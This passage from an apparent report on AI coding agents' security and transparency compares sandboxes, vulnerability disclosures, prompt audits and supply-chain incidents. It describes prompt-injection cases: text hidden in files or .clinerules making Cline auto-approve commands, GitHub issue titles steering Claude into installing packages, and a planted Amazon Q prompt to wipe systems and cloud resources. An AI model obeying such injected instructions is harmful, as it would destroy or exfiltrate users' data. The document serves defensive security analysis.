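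| Mistral Vibe | Permissions by tool, command and file path, then the user | None |
| OpenCode | Rules applied to parsed commands; most actions inside the project allowed | None |
| Hermes | Patterns for dangerous commands, optional model review | None locally; containers or remote machines optional |
| Pi | None by default; extensions can add it | None by default; extensions can add it |
| Aider | User confirmation, no risk assessment | None |
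| mini-SWE-agent | Limits on steps, cost and time; optional confirmation | Containers and other options |
| OpenClaw | Permissions by role, approval for some actions | None |

Whether an agent is open source does not predict how well it restricts the commands it runs. Codex has the most elaborate sandbox in the study, while OpenCode and Pi have none by default, and all three are open source. Codex keeps a project's `.git` folder read-only even when the model may write to the rest of the project. This matters because Git can run commands defined in that folder.

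Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That risk is real, but without extensions, Pi can run any command with the user's own permissions.

Codex and Hermes have smaller safeguards against problems that reviewers have found elsewhere. Anyone writing approval rules for Codex can add examples of commands that a rule should and shouldn't match, and the client tests the rule against them when it loads the file. This could catch mistakes like those RyotaK found, if the rule's writer includes the right example. Hermes blocks 12 kinds of destructive command even when the user has turned approvals off. It reads that setting only once, at startup, so a prompt injection cannot change it during the session.

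In the exposed source, Claude Code refused background subagents' actions that needed approval, because no user was there to answer the request. A reviewer who tested only the main agent would not have seen this.

Reviewers can misdescribe an agent even when they can read its source code. In the July edition, Barbaste and colleagues corrected their April descriptions of the language of Codex's rules and of how Mistral Vibe matched edits. Reviewers can learn little from the findings on Gemini CLI about its closed successor, Antigravity CLI, which may use a different sandbox.

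### Two reviews side by side

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reviewed Cline in August 2025. Its report, *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025), lists three critical flaws and a minor one, all found within two days. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate found two serious flaws in Claude Code while it was still a research preview.

| | Cline, by Mindgard | Claude Code, by Cymulate |
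|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer could read | Published source, including prompts and approval code | Compressed client, partly restored with a software tool |
| Main cause | The model's own judgement controlled approval | Faulty checks in the client's code |
| Fix | Attacks failed in version 3.35.0; changes not explained | Versions 0.2.111 and 1.0.20 |
| Time to fix | At most 65 days | Unknown, because Cymulate gives no report date |
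| Vendor's response | Acknowledged the flaws after 63 days | "Fast, professional response" |

All three critical flaws in Cline involved its old approval step, in which the model marked each command as safe or risky. Mindgard tested the default settings, under which commands marked safe ran without the user's approval. In the first flaw, text hidden in a source file could get the model to send out a secret with a command it marked as safe. In the second, a project's `.clinerules` file could instruct the model to mark every command as safe. In the third, a script could change after the model classified it but before it ran. The minor flaw was an error message revealing that Sonic, a model Cline offered without naming its maker, was a Grok model from xAI.

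Mindgard reported the flaws on 27 August and sent three emails that went unanswered. After it asked for a contact on LinkedIn, Cline's vice-president of engineering acknowledged the flaws on 29 October and promised better documentation, but did not commit to changing the code. Two days later, Mindgard found that the attacks no longer worked. In two of the three tests, the model recognised the malicious instructions, and in the third it didn't follow them. An improved model could explain all three results, so they don't show that Cline had repaired the approval step. Anyone could have checked by comparing the two versions of the source code, but Mindgard did not analyse the changes in depth.

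After finding another developer's public work on making Claude Code's compressed program readable, Beber did the same with a tool called WebCrack and interpreted the result with Claude's help. The first flaw was in the check that kept the agent inside its project folder. The client only tested whether a file's path began with the folder's path, so if the project was in `/work/shop`, a file in `/work/shop-private` would have passed. Beber had already found this error in another Anthropic product and looked for it here. The second flaw, in how the client parsed commands, let an attacker hide a forbidden command inside a permitted one.

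GitLab's advisories confirm both causes, the faulty path comparison in *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) and the parsing error in *CVE-2025-54795* (2025). According to GitLab, Claude Code's automatic updates delivered the fixes, and Anthropic forced users of versions before 1.0.24 to update.

The Cline findings are less well confirmed. Cline's own advisories were still private when Mindgard published its report on 18 November. Mindgard's two public notices, *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Code Execution via Prompt Injection* (2025) and *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025), give the same causes and dates as its report, but they are not independent confirmation.

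Embrace The Red's two reports come closer to a fair comparison because the same researcher reported data leaks in both products within three days. Anthropic was told on 26 May 2025 and fixed the leak in 11 days. Cline was told on 29 May and had not fixed it more than 90 days later. No one appeared to be reviewing the vulnerability reports sent to Cline. Outsiders could write a fix because the source was public, but someone at Cline still had to read the reports and release the fix.

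Slow responses to security reports are not specific to open-source agents. Oasis Security reported a later flaw in Cline and said that Cline's team "responded very quickly", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents*. Anthropic took two months to fix the API key flaw that Donenfeld and Vanunu reported.

No controlled comparison shows that open agents are safer than closed ones. Counting published vulnerabilities would not answer the question, because popular products attract more researchers and some companies publish more advisories than others. A useful experiment would plant the same flaws in a client's source and its compressed program, give each version to a different group of reviewers, and compare what the groups found in the same time. It would still measure only how easy the client is to review, not how often attackers succeed against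 its users.

Open-source agents have a clearer advantage after a flaw is fixed. INCIBE's entry for the 2026 Cline flaw links to the code change, so outsiders can check whether it removes the cause of the flaw. GitLab's advisory for a 2026 sandbox flaw in Claude Code links to a release, so a reviewer would have to find the change by comparing the compressed programs from before and after the fix.

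### Conflicting instructions in three prompts

Contradictory instructions in a prompt can cause problems even without an attacker. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, searched for such conflicts in the prompts of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Claude Code is closed, but its prompt was easy to obtain because Mason could extract it from the npm package. Gemini CLI's source builds the prompt from many functions, so Mason had to assemble it. The assembled version included every optional section, and users may never have received that exact text.

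For Claude Code, Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and compared related blocks using five rules, such as one for an instruction that requires what another forbids. This produced 21 hand-labelled problems:

- four direct contradictions
- 13 overlaps, in which several places give the same rule in slightly different words
- two cases of unclear priority
- two unstated dependencies.

All four contradictions concerned TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a task list. The general instructions required the model to use it always, while those for commits and pull requests prohibited its use. A model preparing a commit had to break one of these instructions, and the user would see no error message.

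In a second method, language models read each prompt and noted anything interesting. Each model received the earlier findings and was told not to repeat them.

| Prompt | Lines | Models used | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,490 | 10 | 116 |
| Codex | 298 | 2 | 15 |
| Gemini CLI | 245 | 3 | 21 |

The 152 findings are not a count of bugs. In October 2026, Mason corrected the paper's claims that a person had reviewed all the findings and that the models had confirmed each other's. Nobody had recorded a verdict on each finding, and the models could not confirm each other's findings because they had been told not to repeat them. The totals are also a poor basis for comparing products. The first two models to read Claude Code's prompt produced 30 findings, twice as many as for Codex, but Claude Code's prompt is five times as long.

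Gemini CLI could save a user's preferences with a tool called `save_memory`, but the format for its compaction summaries had no place for them. Mason concluded that compaction would delete the preferences, but did not run the client, and they might have reached the model through another part of the request. Mason treats a bug that Google separately reported and fixed as independent confirmation, but that bug caused compaction to enter an infinite loop rather than lose preferences. By July, Google had removed `save_memory`, according to Barbaste and colleagues.

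The whole search cost $0.27 in recorded charges, so a reviewer could repeat it for every release, but would need to check the results against the code. For example, Claude Code's prompt appeared to let subagents start further subagents without limit, but Mason notes that other mechanisms controlled the depth.

### Whether readable prompts help attackers

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. In 2025 guidance quoted by Mindgard, OWASP says the real risk comes from how developers use the prompt, such as storing passwords in it or relying on the model to check permissions. OWASP also expects attackers to work out many of the prompt's rules from the model's responses.

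Mindgard disagrees, arguing that experiments reveal only roughly what a prompt contains, while attackers can learn from the exact wording which phrases and loopholes to exploit. Its review of Cline supports this to some extent. The rule file that switched off approvals gave the exact name of the setting the model had to change, which Mindgard had learned from the prompt. Mindgard did not test whether a plain instruction never to ask for approval would have worked just as well.

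Cline's flaw was that text in a repository could influence the decision to run a command. Hiding the prompt would not have fixed this, even if nobody outside the company had known the setting's name. A fixed check in the client's code would have removed that influence, whether or not the check was public.

Prompts are also hard to hide when the client sends them from the user's machine, as the captures by Paixão and colleagues showed. Embrace The Red began the review of Claude Code by extracting the agent's prompt. Secrecy slightly delays a determined attacker but discourages ordinary users from checking their agent's instructions. Secrecy is more effective for text that stays on the provider's servers, such as OpenAI's system message for Codex, but independent reviewers can't check that text either.

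Readable source code helps attackers more than a readable prompt does. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* (2026) describes a review that began on the evening of the March exposure. An automated search found more than 100 possible flaws. The company narrowed these to three, which it reported to Anthropic within hours. An attacker could have worked just as fast. All three flaws were in code that ran outside the model's tool calls, for example when the client obtained login credentials, so the approval step did not cover them.

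Anthropic closed two of the reports without treating them as vulnerabilities. It argued that an attacker who could change the settings involved could already run code on the machine, or that the feature was working as designed. Phoenix Security, which sells vulnerability-management tools, replied that a malicious repository or an automated build could supply those settings. Both sides could see what the code did, but they disagreed about whose settings the client should trust, and reading the source code could not resolve that.

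## Malicious releases of Cline and Amazon Q Developer

A security review of a public repository covers the code in it, but most users install a package built from that code. Outsiders got their own changes into official packages of two agents with public source, Amazon Q Developer in July 2025 and Cline in February 2026, by exploiting weaknesses in how the makers built and published releases.

### The deletion prompt in Amazon Q

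Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its extension for VS Code is open source. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* used public records to trace two changes that someone using the name lkmanka58 made to the extension's repository on 13 July 2025. The first added a prompt to a file that looked like a backup. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the prompt told an agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and to delete files and cloud resources. The second changed the script that packages the extension, so that production builds downloaded that file and replaced one of the extension's source files with it. Test builds skipped this step, so the project's tests ran on code without the prompt.

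AWS released the result as version 1.84.0 on 17 July. The attacker's code was supposed to start Amazon Q's separate command-line program with the prompt and every tool approved in advance, so the user could not have refused. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a syntax error kept the code from running. Even without the error, users who had not installed the command-line program would presumably have been safe.

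The hacker could change the repository because AWS had given its build service a GitHub token (a credential for programs) with too many permissions. The hacker told 404 Media that submitting a pull request was enough to gain access. Zenity Labs searched for a pull request submitted by lkmanka58 in June, the month the hacker claimed to have submitted it, and found none, but the hacker may have used another account.

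AWS knew about the problem before the press did. AWSInsider (2025) quotes AWS as saying that security researchers reported a possible unapproved change and that AWS then found the commit. Late on 18 July, a pull request with three reviewers, an unusual number for this project, removed the download step. Version 1.85.0 was released about four and a half hours later, about 31 hours after 1.84.0. Fortune (2025) says the compromised version was available for two days.

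The number of people who installed version 1.84.0 is not public. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) gives nearly one million installs, but this is the total for all versions of the extension. AWS told Tom's Hardware that the attack had not affected any customer resources.

AWS did not tell users about the problem until it published a bulletin on 23 July, four days after the corrected release and on the same day as 404 Media's report. AWS at first wrote that someone had "attempted" a change and that no end users were affected. Two days later it updated the bulletin to say that the extension had been distributed with the malicious code. Neither version implies that the code did damage, but users who read only the first had no reason to suspect that their copy contained it. The hacker reportedly wanted to see whether Amazon would admit the problem,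 and McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, concluded that AWS "failed the test".

AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and told users to remove it, including from forks. Tom's Hardware reported that AWS had also changed its rules for outside contributions on 18 July.

### How a GitHub issue exposed Cline's credentials

In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an automated workflow in which Claude read each new GitHub issue and wrote a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, the workflow inserted its title directly into the prompt, and Claude could run shell commands. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by security researcher Adnan Khan, explains how this exposed Cline's releases. In a copy of the repository, Khan wrote issue titles instructing Claude to install a package, and Claude did so in every test. Installing a package can run code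 that the model never sees.

The issue workflow could not publish anything, but it shared a cache (files saved to speed up later jobs) with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could leave altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly workflow to use them, and steal its publishing credentials. Those credentials could also publish ordinary releases, because the registries did not distinguish these from test versions.

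| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately |
| 28 January | Someone else opens an issue containing a prompt injection |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that stolen Cline credentials still work |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan it has revoked all the old credentials |
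| 17 February | Version 2.3.0 of the command-line package appears on npm |

Cline sent Khan no substantive reply to his report or to three follow-up messages before he published. Mindgard had also struggled to get an answer from Cline the previous autumn. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

The attacker probably found Khan's tests in a public repository while Khan was still waiting for an answer, so Khan's later publication probably did not give the attacker the idea. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the deleted issue of 28 January from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. The issue's wording closely resembled Khan's tests. Khan also noticed suspicious failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, which fit this sequence.

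Cline had eight days after the disclosure to prevent the release, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the developers then checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed none active. The stolen token did not appear on that page. Trying to use the old token would have been a better check.

### What version 2.3.0 did

The attacker published version 2.3.0 at 11:26 UTC, or 3:26 a.m. in California. It added one instruction, which installed the latest version of OpenClaw whenever someone installed Cline. The Cline program itself was unchanged from version 2.2.3. About eight hours later, Cline published version 2.4.0, marked 2.3.0 as deprecated and revoked the correct token. Deprecating a version on npm adds a warning but does not delete the package, and Plate could still download 2.3.0 afterwards (*Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs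 OpenClaw*, 2026).

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in that time. The figure is plausible, since the package averaged roughly 4,650 downloads every eight hours in the month to 17 February (418,545 in total). Automated build machines also download packages, sometimes repeatedly, so the number of people affected was probably lower. Cline's editor extensions, which had more than five million installs, were not affected.

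The documented harm is an unwanted program on some of these machines. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw OpenClaw installations rise that day. Likhith warns that OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with broad access to the machine, which would give an attacker a foothold. Plate rates the impact as low because the installation did not start this background service. Plate's argument is stronger for users who never started OpenClaw themselves.

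Cline's advisory in the GitHub Advisory Database, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), also rates the severity as low. Bargury objects that the breach was as severe as possible. The rating is reasonable for what the package did, but it understates the attacker's access, because the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords.

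Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but it remained the current version until morning in California. Automatic detection therefore helped only users whose own tools acted on the alert.

Cline removed the issue workflow and stopped using the shared cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It also promised to deal with security reports promptly.

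### Why readable source was not enough

The malicious code in Amazon Q Developer was public for four days before the release. But the extension's main source file was clean, because the packaging script replaced it only during the production build. To find the malicious code, a reviewer had to read that script too and open the file it downloaded, which was stored under a separate tag (a named snapshot of the repository).

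No review of Cline's repository could have found the added instruction, because it existed only in the package that the attacker uploaded directly to npm.

Users can avoid the second problem by building the client from source, though few will do this for every update. They can also compare a new package with the previous one. Plate's company, Endor Labs, does this automatically, and its comparison showed both the new installation instruction and a change of publishing account. Users can make the same comparison with any closed client they can download.

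### Provenance and reproducible builds

Signed provenance is a record of which repository and build workflow produced a package. The build service creates and signs the record, and anyone can check the signature. Provenance is often used with trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a release from a named workflow. The workflow authenticates with a short-lived credential, so there is no long-lived token to steal.

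Cline's earlier releases had used trusted publishing and provenance attestations. Version 2.3.0 had neither, which is how StepSecurity noticed it so quickly. The attacker could bypass trusted publishing because Cline had apparently left token publishing enabled, which npm's documentation strongly recommends restricting. According to Cline's advisory, publishing "now uses OIDC provenance", a form of trusted publishing, but earlier releases already used it. Blocking token publishing would be the more important change, and the advisory does not mention it.

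In November 2025, GitHub, which runs npm, recommended newer tokens or trusted publishing for automated releases (*npm security update*, 2025). In December, it announced that it had revoked all tokens of the oldest type (*npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). Cline's stolen token still worked in February, so it was presumably one of the newer kind.

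Provenance does not show that the code is safe. Amazon's build process produced version 1.84.0 from Amazon's own repository, so a provenance record for it would have been genuine. Provenance also does not protect against an attacker who controls the build workflow. The person who got into Cline's nightly workflow could probably have altered a package there, and the record would still have named the right repository.

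A reproducible build can catch that kind of tampering. The same source, tools and settings always produce exactly the same file, so outsiders can build the package themselves and compare it with the published one. Developers have to set this up carefully, because a date stored in the package or a slightly different tool version is enough to change the file.

| Release | Review of the repository | Provenance check | Independent rebuild |
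|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | Could find the changed packaging script | Would find nothing wrong | Would match with production settings, and differ without them |
| Cline 2.3.0 | Would find nothing wrong | Found the missing record | Would differ |
| A package altered inside Cline's nightly workflow (hypothetical) | Would find nothing wrong | Would find nothing wrong | Would differ, if built without the altered cache |

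The entries for rebuilds assume that the normal build is reproducible, which neither maker's account of its incident claims.

Cline's npm package has confirmed provenance, but that record does not cover the VS Code extension. Claude Code's binary had a valid Anthropic signature when outsiders examined it in June 2026. The signature proves who signed the file, but not which source code it was built from. Outsiders cannot rebuild Claude Code or Antigravity CLI because they do not have the source. They can try to rebuild Codex, OpenCode or Cline, but their build may not match the published file. npm marks releases that have provenance, so users of Codex and OpenCode can check a version before installing it. They have to repeat the check for each update, as Cline's users found.

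Waiting before installing an update also helps. StepSecurity, which sells a tool for this, suggests two days. Both malicious releases had a replacement within that time. But a tool that picks the newest version older than two days could still install the malicious one while the replacement is too new, unless it also skips versions that the maker has withdrawn or deprecated.

### How openness helped attackers and investigators

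Public development helped the attackers somewhat. The Amazon attacker could study the packaging script before changing it, and anyone could see from Cline's workflow file that strangers could trigger an agent with shell access. Khan found the Cline weakness within 11 days after it was introduced, and his public tests then probably led the Cline attacker to it.

Excessive rights and poor handling of credentials caused the malicious releases, and both can also occur in closed projects. Claude Code is closed source, but Anthropic accepts problem reports for it on a public page. If a company let an agent with shell access and a route to its publishing credentials read such reports, it would have the same weakness as Cline, although attackers would have to discover it by experiment.

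Public records were more clearly useful afterwards. Outsiders could date each change to Amazon Q, and Bargury could show that the attack on Cline began before Khan's disclosure, even though the issue was no longer on GitHub. Cline also used its public release history. On 11 February it told Khan that all 41 npm versions published since December matched the source, which was good evidence that nobody had yet used the stolen token to publish an altered package.

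These records were incomplete. Bargury could not recover some of the attacker's deleted files, and Zenity Labs could not establish how the change to Amazon's packaging script reached the main branch. AWS supplied the missing explanation about the token.

Closed clients depend on the same kinds of registries. On 29 October 2026, a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The affected versions were 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 for Windows and macOS. An Anthropic employee said the company's official channels were unaffected.

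This release was more dangerous than the other two. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that it collected information about the machine and tried to open a connection the attacker could use to reach that machine. *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (OpenSourceMalware, 2026) found that it also added the attacker's login key.

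OpenSourceMalware found the attack without Claude Code's source by comparing the package with the normal one. A single file had changed, with 66 lines inserted before the extension's own code. OpenSourceMalware's first report placed the malicious version on Open VSX, another registry, but Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) and Cursor's own notice point to Cursor's marketplace. OpenSourceMalware did not know how the attacker had published the package. Anthropic develops Claude Code in a private repository, so outsiders could not search its commits and workflows for an answer, although they had done so for Amazon Q and Cline.

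## What vendors disclose, from published source to private audits

Outsiders could investigate the malicious Amazon Q and Cline releases because both makers develop their clients in public. Vendors choose how much of their agents to disclose, and they can later disclose more or less. Microsoft open-sourced a previously closed client in June 2025. Less than a year later, Google began moving individual users from an open client to a closed one.

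### Microsoft opens Copilot Chat

Microsoft owns GitHub and develops the VS Code editor. It announced on 19 May 2025 that it would publish the source of GitHub Copilot Chat, the extension that contains Copilot's agent for VS Code, and did so on 30 June under the permissive MIT licence. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) gives five reasons:

- Better models had reduced the need for "secret sauce" prompting.
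- Editors had come to share the same interface elements, which the community could now refine.
- Developers of other extensions needed the source to debug their own work.
- Users kept asking what data AI editors collect.
- Outside contributors had helped find and fix security flaws in VS Code.

According to VS Code, readers of the released code can see the system prompts, the context the extension sends to the model and the telemetry it collects. Willison searched the code for prompts on the day it was released (*microsoft/vscode-copilot-chat*, 2025).

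| Part of Copilot | Status |
|---|---|
| Chat extension for VS Code | Open since June 2025 |
| Inline suggestions, which appear as the user types | Open since November 2025 |
| Plugin for the Eclipse editor | Open since May 2026 |
| Server-side Copilot service | Closed |

The code for inline suggestions shows when the extension contacts a model. According to VS Code, the extension first tries to reuse an earlier suggestion or a request already in progress. If neither fits, it builds a new prompt from the current file, other open files and the workspace. A user can therefore work out that a password in one open file might reach the provider while they edit another.

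Besides running the model, the service searches code on GitHub by meaning, according to a public work plan in which the VS Code team said the service would stay closed. A reader of the extension's code can find the search request but not how the server ranks the results. The Eclipse plugin's open code likewise shows only the part of Copilot that runs on developers' machines, although GitHub (2026) told them that with this code open, "you can see exactly how Copilot works". The official VS Code program is also not fully open, because Microsoft adds proprietary branding, telemetry and connections to its own services (Visual Studio Magazine, *Microsoft Delays VS Code May 2025 Release*, 2025).

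Microsoft also planned to leave out the chat extension's development history, because its staff would have needed to check thousands of commits for confidential material. Outsiders can follow changes to the prompts from the release onwards, but they can't look up why someone added an older line. They might not have found the reason even in a full history, since Paixão and colleagues found explanations for few of the changes to instructions in other open projects.

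### Google moves individual users to a closed client

Google launched Gemini CLI five days before Microsoft released Copilot Chat's source. Mullen and Salva (2025) presented Gemini CLI's open-source licence as a security benefit in *Gemini CLI*, because developers could inspect the code and "verify its security implications".

On 19 May 2026, Google announced that Antigravity CLI would replace Gemini CLI for individuals. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that Gemini CLI stopped serving free users and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers on 18 June. Companies with a Standard or Enterprise licence kept their access. Product manager Dmitry Lyalin said the repository would stay under the Apache 2.0 licence and Google would keep updating it for enterprise customers (Vigliarolo, 2026, *Bye-bye, Gemini CLI; Google's gone and swapped you for a closed-source AI*).

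Google left the old code open but cut most individuals off from the service that made it useful. Some can still connect with an API key. Google mentioned only paid keys in its announcement, but Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review*, checked in October, found that a free key also worked. A single task used up the free key's daily allowance for the Flash model.

A full copy of the announcement survives as Google's *重要更新:将 Gemini CLI 过渡到 Antigravity CLI* (2026). Google wrote that users now needed several agents working together, that it could serve them best with a single product, and that the new client would be faster. These reasons support merging the products but don't explain why the new client is closed, since an open client could connect to the same servers.

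Some developers accused Google of using their contributions to Gemini CLI to improve a closed product. The project had hundreds of contributors and 6,000 merged pull requests. The Apache licence allows Google to reuse such code in proprietary software, so the complaint is more about fairness than law. Outsiders can't check how much of the contributed code Google reused, because they don't have the new client's source.

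Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI Into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) describes Antigravity CLI as one way into a larger platform, whereas Gemini CLI was a standalone product. Google says in its announcement that the platform includes a "server-side harness", but doesn't explain there how the client and the servers divide the work. If Google has moved part of the agent's loop to its servers, publishing the source of Antigravity CLI would reveal less than the source of Gemini CLI does.

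### Published prompts without source

A vendor can also publish its prompts while keeping the program closed. Anthropic has done this for its Claude chat products since August 2024. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* (2024) reported that month that Anthropic would log changes to the default prompts.

The published text is incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the versions used in other chats. Willison found that the tool descriptions were also missing, and obtained a list by asking Claude to copy them out. This is quick, but a model can omit or reword parts, so a recording of the request sent to the model is better evidence. Leaving out tool descriptions would matter more for a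 coding agent, because tool definitions can make up most of the request.

Anthropic's prompt pages cover the Claude website and apps but not Claude Code, and there is no public sign that the company publishes Claude Code's prompts elsewhere, so readers still depend on outsiders who extract them. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared extracted copies from before and after the September 2025 release of version 2.0, and found that the system prompt had shrunk from 188 lines to 169 and the tool definitions from 869 to 851. Most of the text had not changed, although the release came with a new model.

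Piebald (2026) keeps the most extensive public list. On 12 June 2026, it grew from 350 prompts to 515, mainly because Piebald widened its coverage. Anyone who treated the earlier list as complete would have missed about a third of the texts. Without an official total, nobody can tell how many are still missing.

Users can change the prompt without seeing it. Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts* describes an option that adds a developer's instructions to the built-in text. The developer has no official copy to check for contradictions between new instructions and existing ones. Auditors could also compare an official copy with a recorded request and ask Anthropic about any differences.

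### What secrecy protects

Makers have reasonable grounds for keeping parts of an agent closed, but the grounds apply to different parts.

Keeping Claude Code closed did not prevent its prompts from overlapping with OpenCode's, which weakens the usual argument that hiding prompts and client code protects a vendor from competitors. Microsoft's remark about "secret sauce" suggests that prompts have lost some of their commercial value. However, Microsoft had less to lose by opening its extension than a company that sells only a client, because most people who run the extension still need Microsoft's closed service.

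The risk that competitors will train models on an agent's output is a better reason for hiding the model's reasoning than for hiding the client's code, because competitors can collect the model's answers without reading that code. Encrypting the reasoning withholds useful training material, but it also hides information from users, as when Codex users could no longer read the instructions to subagents.

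Secrecy is most useful for detecting abuse, as with Claude Code's hidden marker. Even then, a vendor can keep the exact detection rule secret and still tell customers what kind of data the client collects.

Publishing source also costs money. Microsoft planned to review every file in the chat extension, partly because some tests contained information from private bug reports. The team had to give contributors access to models and to a store of earlier model responses, so that a test would call a model only if a prompt had changed. It also had to sort out bug reports spread over three repositories, many of them about the closed service. A small company may not be able to afford this. Roo Code's closure showed that a large audience does not guarantee the money. A maker could save some of the cost by publishing each release without accepting outside contributions, and auditors could still read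 the code.

### Certificates and confidential reports

A vendor that won't publish its source code can have an outside firm audit the company and share the report with customers. Business customers often ask for these reports before they buy. The common types of report cover different things.

| Document | What the examiner assesses | What it leaves open about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Whether the company's security controls are suitably designed on a given date | Whether staff follow them |
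| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Whether the controls also worked over a period, usually several months | What the client sends and what the model does |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Whether the company has a system for managing information security | Whether a particular release has flaws |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether it has a system for managing its AI work | Whether the agent's summaries are accurate |
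| Penetration test report | Whether hired testers could break into the agreed targets | Anything outside the agreed targets and dates |

SOC 2 is a standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company being audited describes the system that the auditor will examine, and customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the report. Customers can get ISO certificates more easily, but these only briefly state the audit's scope and include little about what the auditor found.

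These audits might have caught some of the failures of 2025 and 2026. An auditor testing how a company manages credentials might have noticed that a token in Amazon's build service had too many permissions, or that Cline had not revoked the right token. Finding either problem would not have required knowledge of language models. But even a good audit would probably have passed Claude Code's hidden marker, because auditors check whether staff followed the company's process for approving changes, and Anthropic's own team had launched the marker deliberately.

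A penetration test can examine the agent more directly if its scope includes the right attacks. A test limited to the maker's website and servers would miss the flaws that RyotaK found in the approval rules and those that Donenfeld and Vanunu found in the project settings. A customer should ask whether the testers opened a malicious repository in the client, which version they used and whether they retested the fixes. The answers soon go out of date, because a client like Claude Code changes so often that most releases will never have been tested individually.

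The vendor also normally chooses and pays the auditor. Confidentiality lets auditors look at material that the vendor would never publish. But the public can't check the report, and customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement usually can't discuss it with each other.

### What 30 makers told the public

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveys what makers disclose about 30 agents. Its researchers chose highly agentic and widely used products because these are likely to have the greatest effect, and accepted that they would miss smaller and newer ones. They used public documents and correspondence with developers to record information in six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety.

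The researchers found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. They judged 13 agents to have the highest levels of autonomy. The makers of only four of these, including Codex and Claude Code, had published any safety evaluation of the agent's own actions.

Two of the main coding agents, Codex with an open client and Claude Code with a closed one, did better on disclosure than most of the field. Vendors decide separately whether to publish source code and whether to publish safety tests. The Codex source shows how the sandbox works, but finding out how often the model tries something harmful takes repeated tests. A published evaluation of Claude Code can give that rate without revealing the approval code.

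The Index measures disclosure, so a low score doesn't show that an agent is dangerous. The company may have tested it carefully and kept the results private. Nor does disclosure show that an agent is safe, because a maker that publishes even one narrow evaluation counts as having disclosed something.

### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's weights and internal computations and train it further. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the company built and runs the system, such as code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

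Critics of black-box tests argue that they are a poor guide to cases the auditor did not try, can't separate the parts of a system, and give little help in repairing a fault. In the dispute over Claude Code's quality in spring 2026, for example, an outside tester could have measured worse results without being able to tell which change was responsible.

Coding agents are less closed than this scheme suggests, because auditors can examine the client on their own machines without the maker's help. But auditors still need outside-the-box access to see records such as those that explained the goblin line in Codex's instructions.

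Casper and colleagues suggest that a company could give auditors white-box access without publishing its model, by having them work under contract through a restricted interface or on its premises. The same arrangement would suit the encrypted instructions to subagents in Codex. With customers' consent, OpenAI could let an auditor compare a sample of readable instructions with what the subagents did, and publish the error rate. That would show how often delegation goes wrong in general, but a user with a broken invoice module would still need the instruction from their own session.

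Relying on the vendor's cooperation can weaken an audit. A vendor that knows which cases an auditor will examine can prepare for them, and it may reserve the right to approve the report. An independent researcher who buys the product and records its requests has less access but doesn't need permission to publish.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

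These articles do not apply to ordinary coding agents. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Writing and testing software is not listed, so the AI Act does not oblige every company to log its coding agents. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the start for Annex III uses. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, but a later start would not extend the duty to ordinary programming.

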